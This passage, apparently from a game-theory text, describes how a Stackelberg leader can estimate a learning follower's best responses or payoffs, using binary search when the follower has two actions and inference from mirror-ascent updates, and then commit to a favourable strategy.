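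It is enough for the leader to estimate the follower's inverse response sets, or its payoffs up to the usual scale and row constants, using a vanishing share of the rounds. The leader can then commit slightly inside the best region, as before. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which some knowledge of the follower's algorithm makes this possible.

In one setting, the follower has two actions and always shifts probability toward the one that would have done better against the leader's last choice. The leader can infer from the direction of the shift which action is the best response to that choice, so it can use binary search to find the point where the follower's best response changes. Whether a similar method works when the follower has more than two actions is an open problem.

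In the other case, the follower uses mirror ascent, which gradually adjusts its probabilities according to its payoffs. The leader knows the size and form of these adjustments. It plays each of its actions in turn and infers the differences between the follower's payoffs from how far the follower's probabilities move. If the adjustments are noisy, the leader repeats each action and averages the results.
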